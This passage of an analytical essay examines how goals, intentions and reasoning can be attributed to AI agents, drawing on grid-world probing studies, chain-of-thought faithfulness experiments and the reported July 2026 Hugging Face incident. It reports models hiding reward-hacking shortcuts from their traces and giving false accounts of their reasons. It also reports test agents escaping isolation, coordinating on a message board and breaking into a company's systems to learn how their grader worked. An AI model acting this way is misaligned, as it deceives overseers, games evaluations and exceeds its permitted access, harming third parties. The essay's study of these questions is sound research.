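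In another paper, on whether AI models can be artists, Williams and five colleagues argue that all three kinds of intention philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some models. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that matching a model's internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile to answer the questions people care about. The rhyme studies partly support this objection, because whether a Qwen model counted as planning backward depended on how the researchers tested it. But a reader who has only the couplet cannot tell whether the model chose the rhyme at the line break or at the last moment, since the couplet can read the same either way.

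## A language agent in a grid world: inferring goals from behaviour and from internal states

When a model writes a couplet, we know that the second line has to rhyme, but we may have to infer an agent's end from its movements, which can fit several ends. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to address this problem by examining a language model's activations as well as its moves.

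The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It received a grid as text, with A for its position, G for the goal, # for a wall and an underscore for an open square. Its instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible. At each turn the model wrote brief reasoning and then one move (up, down, left or right). It received the whole grid each turn, so it never had to explore or remember anything.

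### Two goals, one path

Suppose a grid has only two rows and four columns, and one square contains a key (K).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A | _ | K | G |
| Bottom row | _ | _ | _ | _ |

The agent moves right three times. This is the only shortest route whether its end is to reach G or to collect the key and then reach G, so we can't learn which end it has by watching it on this grid. We would learn more by moving the key down one square. An agent that aims only to reach G would still go straight along the top row, while one that also aims to collect the key would go down to fetch it and take five steps.

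Suppose we move the key and the agent does go down. It may be after the key, or it may be after G and have a false belief about where G is. It may also know where G is and have planned badly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, a 2021 paper on how people interpret such errors, uses mazes with keys and doors to separate some of these cases. In some examples the agent takes a few false steps and then corrects itself. In others it uses up its keys too early and can never reach its goal, a gem. The agent's later moves can therefore help us interpret a wrong turn, but only if we assume something about how well it plans.

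Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. They describe an agent as a planner p, which takes a reward function R (a score for each act in each situation) and produces a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Several pairs of planner and reward always produce the same policy:

- The planner ignores the rewards and always produces π, and every reward is zero.
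- The planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward, and R gives 1 to each act in π and 0 to every other act.
- The planner picks the act with the lowest reward, and R gives −1 to each act in π and 0 to every other act.

On the third description, the agent in our grid dislikes every step towards G and always does what it dislikes most. This is absurd, but it fits every move the agent could make on any grid. We cannot rule it out by preferring the simplest explanation, because once we can describe π, we need only a few more words to describe any of these pairs. We reject it because we assume that agents are roughly rational, which we cannot establish from their behaviour.

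Even if we know an agent's goal and assume that it is rational, we may not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how patients fare on each. Two causal models fit everything it has observed. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. According to one model, the first treatment will now work for 20 per cent of patients and the second for 80 per cent. According to the other, the first will work for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. We cannot tell which treatment the system will choose, because we do not know which model it has. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new situation was already common in the old data.

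### How the model moved

Arghal and colleagues made 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares on a side, ranging from open grids to mazes without loops. They ran the agent ten times on each and used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes. On the smallest grids 97.3 per cent of the agent's moves followed a shortest route, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 66.6 per cent of its moves in the densest mazes followed a shortest route.

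When the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, the model did about as well as before. They took this as evidence that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of a layout. The evidence is rather weak if starts and goals were placed at random. A general tendency to move right, for example, would then help on about as many grids as it harmed, both before and after a rotation, so performance would stay about the same.

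The model showed a clearer bias towards keys. When a locked door blocked the way to G, it fetched the key and reached G in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to G, one of them with a useless key on it, and the model picked up this key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having. If so, its detours could come from a cached policy, a false belief that the key would be useful, or a second goal, and we cannot tell which from its moves.

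Poor planning can make a goal even harder to identify. In trial runs, the researchers hid most of the grid until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model of the time, avoided the walls but still returned to known dead ends. The researchers dropped this version of the task because they could not tell whether the agent lacked ability or goal-directedness.

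### Reading the model's map

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began reasoning. They then trained probes to predict what was on each square from these activations. A probe with one hidden layer classified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly, while the best result for a linear probe was 39 per cent. Either the model stores its map in a form that a linear probe cannot decode, or the larger probe computes part of the map itself.

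The probe located the agent and the goal approximately more reliably than it identified their exact squares. It labelled the true goal square correctly at least 83 per cent of the time, but it also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. On the largest grids, according to the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues, only 7 per cent of its goal labels were correct. The probe's training may explain part of this imprecision, because the researchers repeated examples of the rarer kinds of square until all kinds were equally common. The square that the probe rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two squares from the true one.

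They used this decoded map to reinterpret the model's mistakes. Suppose G is directly above the agent, and the agent moves right. This move is wrong in the actual grid, but if the decoded map has G above and to the right, the move is on a shortest route to G on that map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map.

| Grids | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
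|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few obstacles (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Densest mazes (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The researchers conclude that many of the model's apparent failures come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. That would tell us more than watching its moves does, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Overall, the moves fitted the true grid better than the decoded map (about 87 per cent against 82.5). Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the true grid (86.6 per cent on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest). So the model often had better information than the probe recovered.

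Some of the apparent false beliefs may therefore be the probe's errors. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often on a shortest route, so many wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate map by luck. In a maze, usually only one direction is right. This could explain why 88.4 per cent of mistaken moves would have been right on the decoded map when there were few obstacles, but only 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes. Researchers could test this by comparing the decoded map with maps in which they move the agent and the goal by similar distances at random. Arghal and colleagues tried allowing several likely positions for the agent and the goal. The maps then accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did, but each extra position also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

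"Goal" here is only the researchers' label for the square marked G. A probe that finds this square shows that the model represents the square's location, but it doesn't show that reaching the square is one of the model's ends. A system whose end was to avoid G would also need to represent where G is.

### Planned moves and a failed intervention

Evidence about future moves would come closer to showing an if-then calculation. The researchers trained a second kind of probe to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same activations. It had to predict all ten at once, so it could not build a route from its own earlier guesses. The best probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. But it got the first five moves all right more often before the reasoning, in 7.3 per cent of cases. The map also became harder to read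 after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model's activations shift from representing the layout of the grid and the longer route to representing the next move.

Random guessing would get five moves in a row right about 0.1 per cent of the time, so 7.3 per cent is well above chance. However, routes through a grid seldom double back and often continue in a straight line, so a probe that could read only the first move might predict some of the rest. It might also work out part of a route from the positions of A and G. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which is some evidence that the probes were not solving the mazes themselves.

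Causal interventions did not settle whether the model uses any of this information. The researchers took pairs of small grids that differed in the position of A or G and had no correct move in common, and patched activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but doing this at the grid's symbols is much like giving the model the other grid as input. The evidence from Sokoban is stronger because researchers wrote a new route into the network and the player followed it.

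### Intention as a reason for acting

Another approach is to ask which outcomes made a difference to the agent's choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if another act would have served the agent at least as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

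Some acts have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, so the formal definition looks for a set of outcomes. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π′. It intends the outcomes in Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y guaranteed,

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. "Guaranteed" means that the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have under π. A further clause limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent's choice makes a difference, so that it does not intend what would have happened by luck.

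Let reaching G in our small grid be worth 10, let each step cost 1, and let π′ be to stay put. An agent that cares only about G gets 10 − 3 = 7 by walking there in three steps. If it were guaranteed to end up at G anyway, staying put would be worth 10, which is more than 7, so it intends to reach G. If it were guaranteed only the key, staying put would be worth 0, which is less than 7, so it does not intend to get the key, even though it picks the key up.

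A different agent might also value the key at 10. Walking would give it 20 − 3 = 17. Staying put would give it only 10 if only one outcome were guaranteed, but 20 if both were. So this agent intends both outcomes, although its path is identical.

The definition also covers means. Suppose we move the key to the square below, put a locked door in front of G and wall off the other way in. The agent that cares only about G now takes five steps and gets 5. If the direct route also gave it the key, that route would be worth 7, which is more than 5, so by the definition the agent intends to get the key as a means to reaching G.

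To make these calculations, we need to know what the agent believes and how much it values each outcome. When we know neither, we can use Ward and colleagues' behavioural version, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. In the grid, we could give the agent the key at the start and see whether it still makes the detour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such changes and never changes its policy unless it gains by doing so. GPT-OSS-20B does not meet this condition, since it sometimes collects keys that open nothing.

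They apply the behavioural version to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. An agent that intends to get the coin would then take the same path as one that intends to reach the end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it continued to the end of the level as before, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places no longer headed for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

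### What the tests found in 2024

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, the model had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but continued if the user had said "apple". When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", the model first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then "banana".

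In a less clear case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was mentioned explicitly. So the test for goals has the original difficulty that a change in behaviour may come from a change in either beliefs or priorities.

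Later that year, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into sets of multiple-choice questions. A model scored on a question about helpfulness if it chose a helpful act and then, when told that the act's outcome had already occurred, chose a different helpful act. GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly. Other questions offered an unethical means to an end, such as spreading rumours about a superior in order to get their job. To count as intending this, a model had to choose the rumours when there was no other suitable job and a harmless act when there was one. No model did so consistently. Llama models often chose the unethical act even when they no longer needed it, which is worrying but does not count as intending a means. GPT-4 wrote the questions, so its scores are open to doubt,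 and all these models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

### An outcome's role and the process behind it

Like the devaluation test for rats, this test shows whether a choice depends on an outcome, but not how the dependence arises. GPT-4 might have represented what calling an ambulance would achieve, or training might have given it one response to a heart attack and another to a heart attack with help already on the way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, a 2026 paper that adopts the definition, describes it as behavioural rather than mentalistic.

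Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural version applies to a very broad range of systems. If any change in what a system does is enough for intention, as it was in the tests on GPT-4, even a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it leaves the heat off when another heater keeps the room warm.

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free agent can act with intent although it only looks up its next act. They cite a legal definition on which someone intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They point out that this definition doesn't require planning, and that people act intentionally out of habit. That seems right about people, but the definition does require a belief about what the act might bring about, which a person acting from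 habit usually has and a model-free agent may lack.

### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. Their main example is a mouse in a grid with some cheese. A behavioural measure might count the mouse as directed at the cheese if assuming that goal predicts its movements well. But the same movements may fit the goal of eating this particular cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops hunger, and we can always divide the goal more finely. If a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes, wandering at random is a perfect way of reaching the black hole. With two mice, each may have to guess whether the other is bluffing, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

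Rajcic and Søgaard think that internal methods work no better than behavioural ones. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so there may be no common state for a probe to find. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse might search for something yellow, and find cheese, without representing cheese. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well an observer's model fits a system.

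The best reply is that a measurement can be coarse without being subjective. Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two goals that had predicted the same path, and the result did not depend on who was watching. The experiment left open whether the agent was pursuing coins in general or only round yellow things, but another experiment could test that. The black hole is a problem only for measures that don't separate success from effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate them. It first estimates what a model can do from its performance on subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities on the whole task. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this might deal with cases like the black hole.

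The failed probes are weak evidence against internal methods in general. They compared the raw weights of many separate networks, whereas the probes in the grid study used one network's activations on different inputs. If the same goal has a different mechanism in each system, researchers may need a new probe for each system, but the mechanisms may still be detectable.

This reply answers only part of the objection. An observer still has to choose which outcomes to guarantee and which alternatives to compare, and a goal nobody thought of will not appear in the results. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and study features such as persistence without first deciding what the agents' goals are. But an observer needs some idea of what an agent is persisting in to say that it persists rather than merely repeats itself.

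## Reasoning models: whether the written plan is the reasoning that produces the action

The agent in the grid world wrote a few lines of reasoning before each move. If we want to know why it moved, reading those lines seems more sensible than training probes on its activations. Developers call a model that writes like this before it answers or acts a reasoning model, and they call the text its chain of thought, or trace. Suppose a user asks such a model to get her to Leeds by noon, and it writes:

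> She needs to be in Leeds by noon. The 9:15 gets in at 11:40 and the 9:45 at 12:10. Only the 9:15 will get her there in time, so I'll book it.

It then books the 9:15. The trace contains an end, a prediction of the result of each of two acts, and a choice based on those predictions. A person who thought these sentences and booked the train because of them would be reasoning about what to do. But the model may have selected the 9:15 before it wrote the trace, perhaps because that train came first in the timetable.

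*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still be wrong, for example if the model misread the timetable, acted on the misreading and included it in the trace. A trace that correctly compares arrival times would be unfaithful if the model had picked the first train in the list.

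The usual training does not guarantee faithfulness. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1. The model attempted many problems, writing a trace and an answer each time. A separate program checked the answers, and training made the attempts with correct answers more likely. The program ignored the traces, so training reinforced a bad argument that ended in the right answer as much as a good one. An earlier version of the model tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek gave the released version extra training to make its traces easier to read.

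### Constant time per token

Some critics have argued that a language model could not be reasoning at all, whatever it writes. Maar and colleagues quote one such argument, from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), that a model cannot do principled reasoning because it spends constant time on each token. Kambhampati and colleagues imagine asking a model whether a theorem follows from some axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If the theorem follows, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the search may never end, and there is no general way to know how long to wait. A model that must answer yes or no with its next token spends the same time on every theorem, so it cannot be working out the answer on the hard ones.

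This is a good argument about a single token, but a model that writes a trace runs once for each token. The small model Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so one forward pass allows a chain of at most 36 layers. What the last layers compute can reach the early layers of the next pass only through the token the model has just written, which the next pass takes in at its first layer. A trace of 200 tokens can thus give the model a chain of 200 × 36 = 7,200 layers.

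Millière and Buckner report that writing a chain of thought lets models solve serial problems that they could not solve in a single forward pass. In a serial problem, each step needs the result of the step before. An example is working out where a counter ends up in a board game after a long series of instructions, each of which depends on the square the counter has reached.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, saying that a chain of thought essentially changes the original prompt or training. But the model itself changes the prompt. A person doing long division on paper also changes what is in front of her at each step, and we still say that she did the division. The time for the whole run grows with the length of the trace, so it is no longer constant. Neither a trace of limited length nor a person could settle every question about theorems.

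They also reported that in 2024 asking models to think step by step hardly improved their plans. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems, and only 1 of 600 when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Those results count against the models of the time, which had not been trained the way R1 was, rather than against written reasoning in general.

The reply from written steps shows only that a calculation can take place in a trace. Choosing between two trains probably needs no more than one pass through the model, so the model that booked the 9:15 may not have needed its trace. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models which predict text better before reasoning training also reason better without a chain of thought. So as models improve, fewer of their choices will need written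 steps to supply enough computation.

### Causes missing from the trace

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a model's explanation can omit what determined its answer. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models then often chose (A) for a new question and wrote an argument for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models also used hints without mentioning them.

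Maar and colleagues treat such cases as evidence of unwritten planning, like the planning of rhymes. In their view, the model must already be considering the suggested answer when it begins the explanation, and it chooses steps that lead there. If so, the steps are means to an end, but the end is to arrive at (A), not to find the correct answer. The bias might also work more gradually, by making each step a little more favourable to (A), just as people sometimes argue themselves into a convenient conclusion they hadn't chosen at the start.

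Training can make a model stop writing down a cause of its behaviour without removing that cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that lists the answers the tests expect. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

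The run was small and separate from any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the traces were no longer exposed to this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

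So the model did not need to write about a shortcut to take it. It may have worked out silently that the shortcut would succeed, or training may have turned the shortcut into a cached policy. The figures fit both explanations, as well as a more mundane one, that the model sometimes described its shortcuts in words that Google's measure missed.

### Mazes with the wrong workings

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a trace helps only if it makes sense. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training examples included traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each square it reaches by adding the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it explores the square with the lowest score next. A square 6 steps from the start, and 3 across and 4 up from the goal,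 scores 6 + (3 + 4) = 13. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program can check every line of a trace.

The researchers then gave each maze in the training set the trace of a different maze. A model trained in this way writes out a search through the wrong maze, then gives a path through the right one. These were the results:

- A model trained on paths alone, without traces, solved 10 per cent of new mazes.
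- A model trained on correct traces solved 79.9 per cent.
- A model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3 per cent.

On another kind of maze, with walls scattered at random, a model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for one trained on correct traces. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share increased. They suggest that the consistency of the traces affects the model's accuracy more than their correctness does.

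A swapped trace contains no if-then link about the maze being solved, so the model must find the path some other way, perhaps with help from the additional forward passes. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that such tokens act as a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. The experiment shows that a trace can improve the answer without containing the reasoning. It does not show that models ignore traces that do fit the problem, because these models were trained on traces that were useless as guides to the path.

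Models trained on correct traces also gave some right answers after invalid ones. In a test of harder problems, only 51.8 per cent of the correct paths through the hardest mazes had valid traces. By this measure, however, one illegal step in several thousand tokens makes a trace invalid, even if the rest is sound. Reinforcement learning provides stronger evidence. On the mazes with scattered walls, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. This might be expected when only the answer is rewarded.

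Kambhampati and colleagues discuss a famous trace in which R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem. A person may say this when she suddenly sees something, but they argue that a model has no internal state that could change suddenly, because the next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token of text to process. This argument is weaker than they suggest, since the activations that led to "aha" may encode the discovery of a mistake, and later passes can draw on them. One extra token can also matter a great deal, as adding "not" to an instruction does. An experiment could test whether "aha" marked a discovery in R1.

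### Cutting, swapping and editing traces

*Computation, Not Memory* reports tests of this kind on an agent that had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Messages told the agent that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. If a file started unlocked and its lock changed three times, the agent had to work out that it was locked. When Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning before each command, about 2 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 22.8 per cent when it had to give the command immediately.

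The content of the reasoning mattered too. In a set of saved situations, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49 per cent of its attempts without reasoning and 6 per cent with its own reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with a row of dots of the same length left the rate at 47 per cent, and reasoning written for another episode did not help either. An accurate table of which files were locked reduced the rate only to 32 per cent. Each rate rests on between 28 and 101 attempts, but the difference between the model's own reasoning and the other texts is large. Irrelevant text helped in the mazes but not here, probably because the maze models had learned from irrelevant traces and Qwen3-8B had not.

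The researchers also swapped reasoning traces between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had the trace it wrote for that history, but it moved the file in 43 pairs when given the trace it wrote for the unlocked version. It moved the file about as often, in 45 pairs, when the file was actually unlocked. The model therefore followed the trace even though the true state of the lock was in its prompt. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved similarly in these pairs. But when the lock had changed since the first message, swapping made little difference, and the newer model moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped trace and in 7 with the original.

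In another test, the researchers edited only the statements about the lock. This changed whether the agent moved the file in just one pair. An equivalent edit to the Leeds trace would change "11:40" to "12:40" but keep "So I'll book the 9:15". If the model still booked the 9:15, the booking would depend on the last sentence and not on the arrival times. But the arrival times might have led the model to write that sentence in the first place. To find out, we would have to change the arrival time, delete everything after it and let the model continue.

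*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether changing a model's written step changes its answer, using chains of facts about invented names. Suppose the prompt says that the neighbour of Brell is Tasko and that the teacher of Tasko is Mirv, and asks for the teacher of Brell's neighbour. The model writes "Tasko" as its first step and "Mirv" as its second. The researchers change "Tasko" to "Olvan", delete everything after it and see whether the model now names Olvan's teacher. With chains of two to six steps, Qwen3-4B gave the answer that followed from the changed step 88.2 per cent of the time.

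They also left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the written step with those from a run in which the step had a different result. The model then gave the predicted answer 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when they patched a random position. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how faithful a trace is, since the model may simply reread the altered text. But rereading is one way a written step contributes to the answer, as it is for someone doing long division. The 76.9 per cent figure may also be an underestimate, because the model could still read the original word.

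A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its steps. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4 per cent of cases for two-step chains and only 29.7 per cent for six-step chains. These figures cover only the runs in which the model answered correctly in the required format, fewer than half of its total.

An edit shows that the model would have followed a different step, but in the original run it may have reached the same answer by a second, unwritten route. Cutting the trace helps to rule this out. Qwen3-8B made far more mistakes in the file task when it could not write, so it had no equally good unwritten route there. The file task is therefore the best evidence here that written reasoning produces actions, but it covers only small models in a simple environment, and the edits to the lock statements do not show how much the if-then links contributed.

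### People and models that misreport their reasons

A model may act on its trace and still give a false account of why it acted. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists in which one item nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a reason for leaving that item out into the model's trace, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were hostile (Einstein was human, and "I hate human") and others were mild (pseudoscientists had misused his name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

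| Model | Expected item still listed, hostile reason | Admitted the hostile reason | Admitted the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, the expected item appeared more than 99 per cent of the time, so the models clearly acted on what was in their traces. But they usually gave another explanation, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. In one of the rare admissions, a model described an irrational instruction in its private reasoning, so at least that model could still draw on the trace. Hao and colleagues also found activation patterns associated with flattery and deception while models wrote the false explanations. This suggests that the explanations are not random errors, but it doesn't show that a model had identified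 the true reason and hidden it.

People also leave real influences out of their explanations without lying. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it swinging, as if by accident. Many of them soon tied a weight to one cord, swung it and caught it while holding the other. Most did not mention the hint when Maier asked how they had thought of the solution. One, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

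Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all of them denied that its position had influenced them.

The reports were inaccurate in both experiments, but we should draw different conclusions about the reasoning. The professor was wrong only about where his idea came from. He evidently swung the cord because that would bring it within reach, so he did reason from an end to a means. The shoppers cited a difference in quality that did not exist, and there is no sign of any other reasoning behind their choice. An inaccurate report therefore does not show that there was no reasoning. To judge whether there was any, we need other evidence, such as how well the act suited the end and how it would have changed with the circumstances.

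The same holds for a model's explanation of an answer it has already given. A trace is different because the model produces it before acting, and it may be the process that leads to the act. Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite Nisbett and Wilson, also distinguish traces from after-the-fact explanations. If a trace played no part in the choice, we lose the most obvious candidate for the reasoning as well as a description of it.

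How much that loss matters depends on the task. The model that booked the 9:15 could have compared two arrival times in its activations, so an unfaithful trace would leave open whether it reasoned, and researchers could look for the comparison in the activations. If a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, the intermediate results have to pass through the written tokens. If changing those tokens did not change the action, the model could not have reached it by working through the steps, and a cached policy would be a better explanation.

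## The Hugging Face incident reported in July 2026: ends and means attributed to deployed agents

The agent that moved log files worked in an environment that researchers had built for the purpose, and its actions affected nothing outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on much stronger models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

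The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages on an improvised board and attacked Hugging Face, though no human had directed them to.

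According to early accounts, the agents were after the test answers. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote the day after OpenAI's disclosure that they broke in to steal the answers and cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI risk research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked.

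Many agents could already produce the correct flag. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other runs, held at Hugging Face, would show how the grader checked this. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

It is hard to describe the incident without saying what the agents believed and hoped for. Still, the change from one account to the other shows that evidence can correct a claim about an agent's end. These agents kept going after they had the flag, so by the test tried on the CoinRun agents, getting the flag can't have been their whole reason. But OpenAI also lists looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, and the end may have differed between agents.

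### Talk of goals and talk of civilisations

The best-known account came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described three successive AI "civilizations" and agents that sacrificed themselves for the group. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports the reaction. The economist Christian Catalini replied that the model "did not want to escape" and that the real problem was the race between AI companies, which discourages them from working on security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth worried that Patel's language would distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and lead some to conclude that the agents were conscious. Patel answered that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without concepts such as intention and motivation.

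Two researchers at Google DeepMind also disagreed, as Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to stop using loaded words such as "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin warned that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are.

Raphaël Millière defends talk of goals and plans on more modest grounds. He argues that such talk describes the agents' behaviour concisely and yields counterfactual claims that researchers can test. For example, if the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the grader, they would have stopped if they had known the truth about it.

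Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The single explanation that "they were trying to find out how the grader worked" makes sense of a large share of them. It also predicts that the agents would lose interest in Hugging Face if the break-in revealed nothing about the grader. Activity did drop sharply after a day or so, and Wijk and colleagues think the lack of useful results was part of the reason. The other reason was that many of the agents' runs had ended.

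To test the counterfactual about the grader directly, an experimenter would need to restart an agent from shortly before the attack, tell it that the flag was enough, and see what it did. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this because OpenAI had quarantined the main model. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not query the model either.

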